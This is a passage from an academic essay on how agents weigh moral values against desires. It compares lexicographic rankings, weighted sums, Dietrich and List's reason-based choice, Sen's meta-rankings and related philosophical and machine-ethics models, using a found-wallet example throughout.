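The types also use different logics to reason from norms, but this makes no difference here. The negatively impartial agent goes to the counter because her moral test only sorts options into pass and fail. If two options pass, she chooses the one with higher utility for her, even if the other is morally much better. How much her desires influence her choice therefore depends both on their place in the ranking and on how finely her moral test distinguishes between options.

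In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) rank principles instead of values. Each principle returns a yes or a no for an action, based on whether the action is possible, desired and moral. In one example, a man hides in a friend's house, and a would-be killer asks the friend where he is. The friend can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Only refusing satisfies all three of the friend's principles, so he refuses. He would refuse however he ranked them, so the example doesn't test the ranking.

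The Robin Hood example uses a ranking of principles instead of a weight. Robin wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and his moral rules favor giving to the poor. His first principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral, and nothing he can do satisfies it. The second favors duty, and giving money to Paul, the only poor man, would satisfy it. The third favors desire, and either courting Marian or stealing would satisfy it. Robin gives to Paul because he ranks the second principle above the third. If he had ranked the third higher, he would have courted Marian or stolen.

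μ can't express the first principle, because that principle favors actions that are both desired and moral. If Ruth adopted Robin's principles, and none of her moral rules made it immoral to leave the wallet at the counter, she would leave it there, because only that option satisfies both one of her desires and one of her values. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of desire or rightness, so it can't distinguish Ruth from someone who barely minds missing the train.

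### Trivial gains

The standard objection to lexicographic rules is that a trivial gain on a higher level overrides any loss on the levels below. Suppose Ruth's second value were measured by the owner's chance of getting his wallet back. With μ at 3, she would miss her train, even one to her sister's wedding, to raise that chance from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* avoids this form of the objection because its values are either satisfied or violated. But it still treats small violations as complete ones. At μ = 3, the hospital robot accepts any delay to avoid annoying one person for a second. And once a plan has violated the value "never annoy anyone", that value gives the robot no reason to avoid annoying everyone else in the corridor. A designer could give the robot a separate value for each person and compare plans by how many people they annoy, but that number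 isn't the only thing that matters. The paper concedes that the model is less suited to values that people satisfy by degrees.

One remedy is to ignore small differences. Suppose Ruth treats two chances of return as equal if they differ by less than half a percentage point, and then lets her desires decide between the options.

| Option | Chance of return | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 |
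| B | 99.6% | 5 |
| C | 99.2% | 10 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because the chances in each pair are close enough for her to follow her desires. But she also prefers A to C, because their chances differ by 0.8 points. Her preferences form a cycle, so she has no best option. She could avoid the cycle by sorting the chances into fixed bands, like Sun and Robaldo's categories, but then a tiny difference would again decide her choice if it crossed the edge of a band.

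Uncertainty makes the objection more serious. If a robot's first priority is to minimise the probability of harming someone, and every trip down the corridor carries a tiny risk, it will never leave its charging station. The 2022 model avoids this problem by assuming that the robot knows the result of every action. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) drops that assumption and lets an agent use several moral theories at once. Its method comes from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, who proposed that people facing a risky choice imagine looking back on it from each possible outcome. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

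The objection doesn't show that every priority is a mistake. Many people think no amount of convenience justifies killing someone, but they usually mean deliberate killing. They accept a small risk of killing someone whenever they drive to the shops. A priority is more plausible for a value that an agent either respects or violates, such as "don't murder", than for one that comes in fine degrees.

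### Can weights imitate a ranking?

If there are finitely many levels and the scores on each are whole numbers from 0 to some limit K, a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order exactly. The lowest level gets a weight of 1, the next K + 1, the next (K + 1)², and so on. One point on any level is then worth more than the highest possible scores on all the levels below it combined. Ordinary decimal numbers work this way with K = 9, which is why 300 is greater than 299.

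Even a single moral weight can imitate μ if the values have suitable scores. Suppose each of Ruth's desires is worth 1 point of desirability, not stealing is worth 6 points of ideality, and certain return is worth 1. Her options then have desirability scores of 2, 1 and 0, and ideality scores of 0, 6 and 7. The weighted sum gives these utilities:

| Moral weight w | Keep | Counter | Return | Same ranking as |
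|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | μ = 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | μ = 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | μ = 3 |

The weighted sum can therefore select the counter. It didn't earlier because Ruth gave certain return 6 points and not stealing only 4. Even with her original scores of 6 for the cash and 4 for the train, the sum would select the counter at some moral weight if not stealing were worth more than one and a half times as much as certain return.

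However, the imitation can fail when more desires are added. Suppose the wallet also contains a concert ticket and a book token that Ruth wants. At a moral weight of 0.3, keeping the wallet now has a utility of 2.8, which is higher than the counter's 2.5. With μ at 2, no number of extra desires could make her steal. A designer who uses weights to protect a safety value has to know in advance how many lesser considerations might add up against it, and the weights grow quickly with the number of levels. With ten levels and scores from 0 to 10, the top level needs a weight of 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion.

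Comparison by inclusion is harder to imitate with a utility function, which assigns each option a number. The function can match inclusion wherever inclusion ranks two options, but it can't represent two options as incomparable, because for any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal.

Fixed weights also fail to represent a ranking if the score on a lower-ranked value has no upper limit. Whatever weight Ruth puts on not stealing, a large enough sum of money outweighs it. A utility function can still represent her ranking if the money's contribution levels off. For example, x pounds could add x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, while not stealing adds 1.

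In the 1950s the economist Gérard Debreu showed that some lexicographic orders can't be represented by any utility function. Suppose Ruth cares first about the owner's chance of getting his wallet back, which can be any real number from 0 to 1, and uses catching the train only to break ties. If a utility function represented her preferences, then for each chance, catching the train would have a higher utility than missing it, leaving a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different chances couldn't overlap, because she prefers any higher chance to any lower one, whether or not she catches the train. Every gap would contain at least one fraction, so each chance would need a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

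This proof depends on the order of the criteria. If Ruth cared first about the train and used the owner's chance only to break ties, adding 2 points for catching the train to the owner's chance would give a single score that matches her ranking. Debreu's result therefore applies when a continuous value takes priority over another value, which is also where trivial gains make a strict priority hardest to defend. The result doesn't apply to a computer that stores chances to six decimal places, because the computer can distinguish only about a million of them.

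## Do agents differ in which reasons move them, or in how much?

Weighted sums and rankings of values usually let everything an agent cares about play some part in every choice. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List 2013) instead lets only some of an option's properties influence a given agent at a given time. These properties are the agent's motivating reasons, and they can change from one moment to the next while a single underlying ranking of bundles of properties stays the same. For example, a passenger hurrying for a train may sincerely believe that people should get their wallets back, yet never think about the owner of the one he has just found.

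### One ranking, several preferences

Four properties matter in the wallet example. Keeping the wallet gets Ruth the cash and the train. Leaving it at the counter gets her the train, and the wallet isn't stolen. If she returns it in person, it isn't stolen and the owner is certain to get it back. Suppose she ranks bundles of these properties as follows, from best to worst:

1. not stolen and certain return
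2. certain return
3. train and not stolen
4. cash and train
5. not stolen
6. train
7. none of the four

Dietrich and List call such a ranking a weighing relation. To work out what Ruth prefers, we cross out any properties that don't motivate her and see where the remaining bundles rank. If all four properties motivate her, her options rank fourth, third and first, so she returns the wallet in person.

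Another passenger, Tom, has the same ranking, but the owner's possible loss doesn't move him, so certain return isn't one of his motivating reasons. His only motivating reason for returning the wallet in person is that it isn't stealing, which ranks fifth. He leaves it at the counter, which ranks third. The table shows where each option ranks if the cash and the train are always motivating.

| Moral properties that motivate | Keep | Counter | Return | Choice |
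|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4th | 3rd | 1st | return |
| Not stolen only | 4th | 3rd | 5th | counter |
| Certain return only | 4th | 6th | 2nd | return |
| Neither | 4th | 6th | 7th | keep |

Agents can therefore differ in which properties motivate them, in how they rank the bundles, or in both. Dietrich and List think the distinction matters for resolving disagreements. If Ruth and Tom differ only in what motivates them, Ruth may persuade Tom by getting him to think about the owner. If they rank the bundles differently, it is less clear that talking will help, and Dietrich and List leave open how far deliberation can change a ranking.

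### The axioms and the theorem

Let M be the set of properties that motivate an agent in a given state, and let M(x) be the members of M that option x has. The theory has two axioms:

- **Axiom 1.** If M(x) = M(y), the agent is indifferent between x and y in state M.
- **Axiom 2.** If M grows into a larger set M′, and neither x nor y has any of the added properties, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same.

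Axiom 1 implies that only motivating properties affect an agent's preferences. If Tom cared only about not stealing, he would be indifferent between leaving the wallet at the counter and returning it in person, since neither involves stealing. Axiom 2 implies that if Tom starts to care about whether the owner is certain to get the wallet back, his preference between keeping it and leaving it at the counter can't change, because neither option makes that certain.

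Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences across all her possible states satisfy both axioms if and only if there is a ranking ≥ of bundles such that, for all options x and y and every state M,

x ≿ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

Here x ≿ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y. In words, she prefers whichever option has the better bundle of motivating properties, and she ranks the bundles the same way in every state.

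The harder half of the proof builds the ranking out of the preferences. Suppose that in one state the agent prefers an option with bundle A to an option with bundle B. We want to rank A above B, but in another state she might have the opposite preference between two other options with the same bundles. To rule this out, we consider a third state, in which she is motivated only by the properties that motivate her in both of the first two. Every property in A and B still motivates her, so by Axiom 2 neither preference changes. By Axiom 1, the two options with bundle A are now tied, and so are the two with bundle B, so the two preferences must agree.

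This argument works only if the third state is psychologically possible. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2013) gives an example in which it isn't and the theorem fails.

How Axiom 2 applies also depends on how we describe a moral consideration. "The owner is certain to get it back" is true of one option, but "the owner may lose his wallet" is true of both keeping it and leaving it at the counter. If the second description begins to motivate Tom, Axiom 2 allows his preference between those two options to change. He might decide that if the owner may lose the money anyway, he may as well keep it. Dietrich and List consider a stronger axiom that would forbid this change. Under that axiom, when a property becomes motivating, it can't alter the preference between two options that both have it. They don't adopt it in general, because one consideration can change the significance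 of another.

### When attention shifts

In Dietrich and List's model (*Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, 2016), the context determines which properties motivate an agent. At a dinner party, Pauline and William both think it polite not to take the last fruit of its kind, and both rank being polite above getting a big piece of fruit. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, each takes an apple. The host then adds a small chocolate-covered pear. Pauline still takes an apple, but the smell of chocolate makes William forget about politeness, and he takes the banana. He still ranks a small, polite choice above a big, impolite one, but politeness is no longer one of his motivating reasons.

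The same thing can happen to Ruth. Suppose the only moral property that strikes her at first is that keeping the wallet would be stealing, so she heads for the counter. On the way she looks inside for a name and finds a photograph of the owner's children. She already knew the wallet had an owner, but now his loss is vivid to her, and she returns it in person. An announcement about her train could have the reverse effect by putting the owner out of her mind. Lorini's fixed moral weight does not easily explain why an honest person lapses when the temptation is no stronger than usual. Here Ruth can lapse because a moral property has dropped out of her motivating set, even though her ranking of the bundles has not changed.

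A change of this kind needn't involve any new information. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcoholism who refuses to enter a bar. He predicts that the attractions of wine would become salient inside and reverse his preference for staying sober, although he would learn nothing new about wine there.

The theory doesn't specify what makes a property motivating. The agent may have to attend to the property, or to understand it vividly and not just abstractly. Dietrich and List imagine a policy maker who knows that an invasion would bring both cheap oil and war, but has no real grasp of what war involves, so only the oil motivates him. If noticing or grasping what matters is part of being sensitive to morality, then this sensitivity doesn't depend only on how much weight an agent gives each property.

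### Is this just a weight of zero?

A defender of weighted sums could say that a reason that doesn't move an agent has a weight of 0. This works if there is only one moral property, or if either all the moral properties motivate the agent or none do. When neither moral property motivates Ruth, she ranks keeping the wallet first, the counter second and returning it last, as she does in Lorini's theory with a moral weight of 0.

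Dietrich and List give an example of this simple kind, based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both kinds of player rank bundles of payoffs by their total. A self-interested player is motivated only by his own payoff, so he defects, which gains him 1 whatever the other does. An other-regarding player is motivated by both payoffs, so he cooperates, which lowers his own payoff by 1 but raises the other player's by 2. We could describe the players equally well by giving the other person's payoff a weight of 0 for the self-interested player and 1 for the other-regarding one.

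The reply fails when one moral property can stop moving an agent while another still does. Suppose Tom is moved by the fact that an act would be stealing, but not by the owner's loss, and he goes to the counter. If he has Ruth's original desirability and ideality scores, no value of the single moral weight m yields that choice. Lowering m weakens both moral properties at once, but Tom's choice requires the owner's loss to have no weight and stealing to keep its full weight.

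The defender could instead give each property its own weight. Adding 18 for the cash, 12 for the train, 28 for not stealing and 42 for certain return gives the ranking of seven bundles. These weights are the original points multiplied as in Lorini's rule with an m of 7. Setting the last weight to 0 gives Tom's choice.

But a weight of 0 could mean that Tom considered the owner's loss and didn't care about it, or that he cares about it as much as Ruth does but hasn't thought of it. Either way, he goes to the counter if nobody mentions the owner. If someone does, the indifferent Tom doesn't change his plan, but the forgetful Tom goes to the owner's house instead. To predict this, the model has to record that certain return would be worth 42 to the forgetful Tom if he thought of it, and that it isn't motivating him now. A defender who adds both has adopted the additive version of Dietrich and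 List's theory.

Dietrich and List's general theory also covers agents whom no fixed set of weights can describe, even if we set individual weights to zero in some states. In one of their examples, every car on the market has exactly two of three features: speed, size and environmental friendliness. When speed and size motivate the buyer, he prefers a fast car that isn't big to a big car that isn't fast. In the same way, he puts size ahead of friendliness when those two motivate him, and friendliness ahead of speed when those two do. His preferences are orderly in every state and satisfy both axioms. But fixed weights would have to be greater for speed than for size, for size than for friendliness, and for friendliness than for speed, which is impossible. Such cycles can arise only when some bundles of features don't correspond exactly to any available option. If there were also cars with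 only one of the features, his preferences when all three motivated him would put the single features in a consistent order.

### Silencing

The philosopher John McDowell holds that for a virtuous person, moral requirements silence competing desires rather than outweigh them. When she sees that the situation requires something of her, the attractions of doing anything else don't count for her as reasons. Someone who feels the pull of those attractions and resists it also does the right thing, but she is self-controlled rather than virtuous, a distinction Aristotle drew.

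The weights from the previous example can describe both kinds of person. A self-controlled Ruth gives returning the wallet 70 points and keeping it 30, so she returns it. The cash and the train don't motivate a virtuous Ruth, so returning the wallet still has 70 points but keeping it has none. If the wallet held more cash, worth 60 points instead of 18, keeping it would score 72 for the self-controlled Ruth and she would keep it. The virtuous Ruth would still return it, however much it contained.

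A moral weight at the top of Lorini's scale would have the same effect on McDowell's virtuous person, but it would apply all the time, even when her options were morally equal. She can enjoy money and catch trains when nothing more important is at stake, so it is more accurate to say that her motivating set changes with the situation. The requirement silences "cash taken from someone else's wallet", not cash in general, because nothing in McDowell's view requires her to be unmoved if the owner offers her a reward.

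The theorem's condition on possible states implies that if Ruth is sometimes moved only by her values and sometimes only by her desires, there is also a possible state in which nothing moves her. Severe depression might be such a state, but it is strange that a theory of virtue must allow for it.

A more serious problem for McDowell is that decent people often seem to weigh moral considerations against other things. Suppose Ruth would miss her sister's wedding to return a wallet containing someone's life savings, but not one containing five pounds. McDowell can reply that morality doesn't require her to miss a wedding for five pounds, so no moral requirement silences her reason to attend. But then the wedding has to count when she works out what morality requires. Silencing describes how she is motivated once she has worked that out, and some other rule has to explain how she works it out.

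A motivating set contains only what affects a person's preference, so a virtuous person can be sorry to miss the wedding even if the wedding isn't in her set.

### Exclusionary reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that some reasons are exclusionary. *Getting Exclusionary Reasons Right* (Areias, 2022) explains that an exclusionary reason is a second-order reason to refrain from acting for some other reasons. In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. Sending the boy to an expensive school would prevent Colin from giving up his job to write a book. The promise is a reason for Colin not to let the book influence his decision, though it isn't a reason for or against the school.

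This claim, unlike McDowell's, is about what ought to move an agent, and Colin may still think about his book. Dietrich and List's framework can represent the difference because they also apply it to the reasons that should determine an agent's preferences. The promise removes the book from those reasons, but the book may still motivate him. If he chooses the cheaper school for the sake of the book, he has broken his promise, even if that school is better for his son.

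Exclusion can apply to moral considerations as well as desires. Suppose Ruth works for the railway, which tells its staff to deal with lost property without considering what would be best for the owner. She should then no longer act on certain return. With the same weights as before, leaving the wallet at the counter scores 40, keeping it 30 and returning it 28, so she should leave it at the counter, even though the rule itself adds nothing to that option's score.

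Removing a reason from a set doesn't explain why it was removed. The philosopher John Horty represents the explanation in default logic, where a reason is a default rule leading from a premise to a conclusion. As in BOID, the rules have priorities and an agent can have several that conflict. Horty's addition is that a rule can have as its conclusion that another rule is out of consideration. Ruth's case needs three rules:

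- A: if she finds a wallet, she returns it in person.
- B: if she finds a wallet, she leaves it at the counter.
- C: if she works for the railway, rule A is out.

A has a higher priority than B. A rule is *triggered* if its premise is true and the agent hasn't concluded that the rule is out of consideration. A triggered rule guides her unless it conflicts with her other conclusions or a triggered rule of higher priority defeats it. If Ruth is an ordinary passenger, both A and B are triggered, A defeats B, and she returns the wallet in person. If she works for the railway, C puts A out of consideration, so A isn't triggered. It can't guide her or defeat B, and she goes to the counter. A has the same priority in both cases, but that priority makes no difference unless A is triggered.

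Because exclusion is the conclusion of a rule, another rule can exclude that rule in turn. Suppose we add rule D, which excludes C if the clerk is a known thief. When Ruth sees the thief at the counter, C no longer applies, A is triggered again, and she returns the wallet herself. A model that gave certain return a weight of zero could produce both choices, but a designer would have to change the weight by hand, whereas in Horty's logic the change follows from what Ruth knows.

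On this definition, a weak rule can exclude a strong one. If a colleague casually remarks that staff shouldn't worry about owners, and Ruth has a low-priority rule for following colleagues' advice, the remark could exclude her duty to the owner from consideration. One could require an excluding rule to have at least as high a priority as the rule it excludes, but then Colin's promise could fail to exclude his book simply because the book mattered enough to him, which is when he most needs the promise. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2018) lists the broader phenomenon of undercutting defeat, in which something removes a reason's force without supporting the opposite conclusion, among the problems that earlier work had not treated or had not fully resolved.

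### Can motivating sets explain anything?

If Ruth returns a wallet on Monday, takes one to the counter on Tuesday and keeps one on Wednesday, we can fit all three choices by picking a suitable row of the table for each day. Critics can fairly object that a theory this flexible is compatible with any behaviour.

Dietrich and List answer that the theory can make predictions once we add a single hypothesis about which states are possible, which contexts produce them, or how the agent ranks bundles. For example, if at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 bundles of them, so she can sort her options into at most eight levels of preference. If every context produces the same state, the theory reduces to the standard one with fixed preferences.

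Dietrich and List later added two restrictions. The modeller must list in advance which properties could be relevant, and two contexts can produce different motivating sets only if they differ in one of those properties. If Ruth chose differently on Monday and Tuesday, we can't explain this by saying she was in a different state unless something on the list, such as the sight of a photograph, differed between the two days. They concede that the theory becomes empty if the list contains properties like "being this option in this context", since every choice then has its own reason, but they point out that standard choice theory has the same weakness. If we count an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as different options, no pattern of choices can conflict with a stable preference.

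They compare the theory's dependence on these extra hypotheses with Urbain Le Verrier's attempt to save Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, when Mercury's orbit didn't match its predictions. Extra hypotheses are a normal part of science, but Vulcan was a problem because nothing else supported it.

It is easy to explain away an apparent violation of Axiom 2 by proposing an unobserved motive. Suppose Ruth intends to keep a wallet, and an experimenter draws her attention to whether the owner is certain to get it back. If she now takes it to the counter, she seems to have violated Axiom 2, because neither keeping the wallet nor leaving it there guarantees that the owner will get it back. A defender can say that thinking about the owner also made her see keeping it as stealing. Dietrich and List defend Axiom 2 in this way against the case of a diner who prefers McDonald's to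 an organic vegan restaurant until he starts thinking about Bordeaux wine. Neither place serves wine, but they suggest that sophisticated food has begun to motivate him as well.

This may be true of both Ruth and the diner, but their choices alone can't establish it. Dietrich and List therefore allow evidence other than choices, including what people report and how their brains respond to particular properties. Experiments that vary the context of a moral choice could also help if they measure what people notice as well as what they do. If Ruth said before choosing that the word "stealing" had not crossed her mind, the defence of Axiom 2 would be much harder to believe.

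## Can morality be an attitude to one's own desires?

Some theories place morality in agents' attitudes toward their own desires or preferences. Ruth, for example, may want the cash in the wallet and also wish that she didn't. Lorini calls this the metacognitive view and traces it to the economist Amartya Sen. He contrasts it with the dual view, which he shares with Harsanyi.

### Sympathy and commitment

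In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interests and described two departures from it, sympathy and commitment. Someone who feels sick when she hears about torture has sympathy for the victims. If the news leaves her feeling no worse, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she has a commitment. Acting from sympathy is self-interested in one sense, because helping makes her feel better, but a commitment can lead her to choose an option she expects to leave her worse off.

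Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the smaller one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. This would be a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, at some sacrifice to himself.

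Sen also allows a wider sense of commitment, which covers someone whose choice happens to be the best one for her, as long as she would have made it in some circumstances where it wasn't. This is hard to verify, since people don't always know what they would have done.

He says that commitment involves choosing against one's preferences, but there he uses "preference" to mean a ranking of what would make a person better off. If a preference is instead an agent's overall ranking of her options, a committed person can act on her preference and still make herself worse off.

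### Ranking the rankings

Sen objects that economic theory uses a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to happen and her actual choices. The "rational fool" of his title is a person who has no use for these distinctions. Harsanyi's separate ethical ranking helps a little. But besides lacking a rule for conflicts, as *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) notes, it has no obvious place for someone who makes sacrifices for her neighbourhood or social class, since her motive is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everyone.

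Sen proposed that a morality should rank orderings of the options, not only the options themselves. He called this a meta-ranking. Ruth's three options can be ordered in six ways, and four are enough to illustrate the idea.

| Ordering | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most moral | return | counter | keep |
| Ruth's actual choices | counter | return | keep |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | counter | keep | return |
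| Her interests without sympathy | keep | counter | return |

In the sympathy ordering, keeping the wallet ranks below taking it to the counter, because the thought of the owner's distress would spoil her enjoyment of the cash. A moral meta-ranking might place the four orderings in the table's order, from most to least moral, which is the sequence Sen uses in his illustration.

On an ordinary day, Ruth takes the wallet to the counter, as she would from sympathy alone. If the counter is closed, she returns the wallet in person, although sympathy alone would lead her to keep it. She therefore has a commitment in Sen's wider sense, even though nobody could detect it while the counter was open.

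A meta-ranking can be incomplete. With a moral weight between 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the weighted sum gave Ruth the ordering return, keep, counter. Someone with that ordering chooses better than Ruth actually does when all three options are available, but keeps the wallet if she can't reach the owner. Ruth may be unable to say which of the two orderings is morally better. Sen expected many meta-rankings to be incomplete in this way.

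Choices reveal at most the ordering a person acts on, so a researcher has to ask about the others. Sen points out that such questions can also reveal how large the gaps between options are. Ruth's desirability scores are 10 for keeping the wallet, 4 for the counter and 0 for returning it. An ordering that swaps keeping and the counter reverses a gap of 6, while one that swaps the counter and returning reverses a gap of 4. If Ruth says the second ordering is more like her own, she reveals which gap is larger, which a plain ranking of the options can't show. Sen claims that a researcher could measure her welfare on a cardinal scale as precisely as he liked by repeating the exercise with rankings of higher and higher order. If her answers were consistent, this would supply some of the information that a weighted sum needs.

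### Choosing an ordering in the prisoner's dilemma

Sen's *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player's ordering of these outcomes might be self-interested, conditionally cooperative or unconditionally cooperative.

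| Player's ordering | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | defects | defects |
| Conditionally cooperative | cooperates | defects |
| Unconditionally cooperative | cooperates | cooperates |

A moral meta-ranking puts unconditional cooperation first and self-interest last. Sen imagines a player who asks which ordering she would like the other player to have, and then, in a roughly Kantian spirit, considers having it herself or acting as if she did. If both players act as if they were unconditional cooperators, each gets 2 instead of 1, which is better even by self-interested standards. Two conditional cooperators do equally well if they trust each other. People often cooperate in laboratory versions of the game. Sen suggests that these people may understand more than the theory allows for, whereas some game theorists had concluded that they didn't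 understand the game.

But a self-interested player who expects the other to cooperate still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Her meta-ranking favours one act and her own ordering favours the other, so morality and self-interest still conflict, now at a higher level.

It changes if the players can recognise each other's orderings. The table shows what a player then gets, assuming conditional cooperators trust each other.

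| Player's ordering | Other is self-interested | Other is conditional | Other is unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) considers cases where other people's choices depend on what an agent prefers. He argues that it can be rational for her to revise a preference because having the new one would serve the preferences she has now. For example, a self-interested player about to meet a conditional cooperator would gain a point by becoming a conditional cooperator herself.

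This gives self-interested people a reason to change, but not quite the reason Sen's moral ranking gives. The reason disappears if the player can pretend to be cooperative. It also never favours unconditional over conditional cooperation, since an unconditional cooperator does no better in any column and does worse against a self-interested player. When the other player is an unconditional cooperator, a self-interested player does best to stay selfish and exploit her.

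### Preferring to prefer

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used against Desire-as-Belief, people rank claims about the world, including claims about things they can't control, such as whether tomorrow will be sunny. They can also rank claims about their own preferences, as Jeffrey discusses in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining while preferring to be someone who prefers abstaining. She isn't contradicting herself, because one preference compares two acts and the other compares two states of mind.

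This conflict is harder to fit into decision theory than it looks. If Ruth's moral weight is 3 out of 10, keeping the wallet has a utility of 70 and returning it 30. Suppose she always does what she prefers, and a preference matters to her only because of what it makes her do. Preferring to keep the wallet is then worth 70 and preferring to return it 30, so she is glad to have the preference she has. The smoker's conflict arises only if a preference also matters in itself or has effects besides the act it leads to. For example, if being honest at heart were worth 50 points to Ruth, preferring to return the wallet would be worth 80. She would wish she had that preference but still rank returning the wallet 40 points below keeping it, because returning it reluctantly wouldn't make her honest at heart.

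The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described similar conflicts in terms of desire. Sider sets out Frankfurt's definitions in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person's *will* is the desire that makes her act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. Someone with no second-order volitions, who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, is a *wanton*.

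Frankfurt uses the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts to distinguish wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. The doctor would like to feel his patients' craving so that he could understand them better, but he doesn't want to take the drug, so his second-order desire isn't a volition. An unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, because she wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does, but she takes the drug anyway. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that she is powerless to change her own will, which for Frankfurt means that her will is not free.

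Neither Frankfurt's hierarchy nor Sen's meta-rankings are specifically moral. A miser might want his greed to override his occasional pity, and Sen says that a meta-ranking can express a political ideology or the interests of a class. Only the standard behind a higher-order attitude can make it moral, so these theories still need an account of moral values.

### From a higher attitude to an action

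The unwilling addict shows that a higher-order attitude can leave a person's behaviour unchanged. A theory of motivation has to explain when such an attitude does change behaviour, and Sen says that his meta-rankings provide a structure but not yet a theory.

The attitude might add strength to the desire it favours. If Ruth wants her honesty to win, this might add 50 points to returning the wallet, raising it from 30 to 80, above the 70 points for keeping it. But the attitude is then just one more motive in the sum. The calculation would be the same if the 50 points came from an ordinary moral value, so the metacognitive view would make no difference to what Ruth does.

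A higher-order attitude can also work more slowly. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes can avoid the friends she smokes with, and after some months she may want cigarettes less. So the attitude can matter even if it never overrides a craving directly, though she still needs enough motivation today to stay away from those friends.

Second-order volitions also lead to a regress. If one settles which desire should win, we can ask whether the agent endorses that volition, and then whether she endorses her endorsement. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt introduced wholeheartedness to stop this regress. In her summary of his view, a person has free will when she has clear upper-level commitments that actually yield action. This may be a good account of freedom, but it takes for granted the step from commitment to action.

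James Dreier defended externalism about moral judgment by appealing to a second-order desire. On his account, a good person wants to want whatever she judges right, which leads her to acquire a new desire when her judgment changes. The new desire can be directly for justice or for a friend's welfare, so the account escapes Smith's charge of fetishism. Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, replies that this second-order desire is merely part of being rational, because it makes a person's desires more unified and coherent. If so, it doesn't give externalists a distinctive explanation, since internalists already say that moral judgments motivate people insofar as they are rational.

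### Smith's demand for coherence

Smith's own theory also depends on coherence. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (2024) sets out the three claims that Smith calls the moral problem: moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, they motivate people, and beliefs can't motivate by themselves. Each claim is plausible, but together they seem inconsistent.

Smith's solution is that when Ruth judges it right to return the wallet, she believes that she would want to return it if she were fully rational. If she believes this but has no desire to return it, her attitudes don't fit together, and acquiring the desire would make them fit. A rational person tends towards coherence, so if Ruth is rational, she will tend to acquire the desire without needing a separate desire to be moral.

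*Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* doubts that coherence in this sense can make moral judgments both motivating and objective. *Moral Rationalism and the Normative Status of Desiderative Coherence* (2010) makes the more basic objection that rationality doesn't require coherent desires. Coherence is useful and sometimes morally valuable, but a man who wants to live by the sea and also wants to live near his grandchildren in the mountains has a practical problem and isn't necessarily irrational.

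Ruth could also become coherent by changing her judgment. If she persuades herself that the owner is rich and careless and that keeping the wallet is fine, her judgment fits her desires. Smith can't treat this as an equally rational solution, because he wants rationality to bring desires into line with judgments.

### Measuring the mismatch

In 2008 the philosopher Koutoungos proposed a mathematical model in which people adjust in both directions. He argued that Smith's theory lacks a measure of how strong motives are and needs one, because a new moral judgment affects someone's behaviour only if the motive it produces is stronger than the competing motives.

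In the model, an agent can do only one of several actions. She ranks them by how right she judges them to be, and she also desires each with some intensity. Her incoherence is the mismatch between this ranking and the order of the actions by how strongly she desires them. In Koutoungos's example, the agent has five actions to choose from and most wants to do the one she judges third best.

| Rank by moral judgment | Intensity of desire | Intensity if the orders matched | Difference |
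|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The third column contains the same five intensities, rearranged so that the agent most wants what she judges best. Dividing the total difference by the total intensity gives a mismatch of 1.0/1.9, or about 0.526.

Two traits determine what she does about it. Moral sensitivity, S, pushes her to revise her desires, and desire attachment, e, resists. By the time they reach a balance, she has removed this much of the mismatch:

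mismatch × S/(S + e).

If S is 3 and e is 1, she removes three quarters of it, about 0.395, leaving 0.132. She removes half if S and e are equal, and all of it if e is 0.

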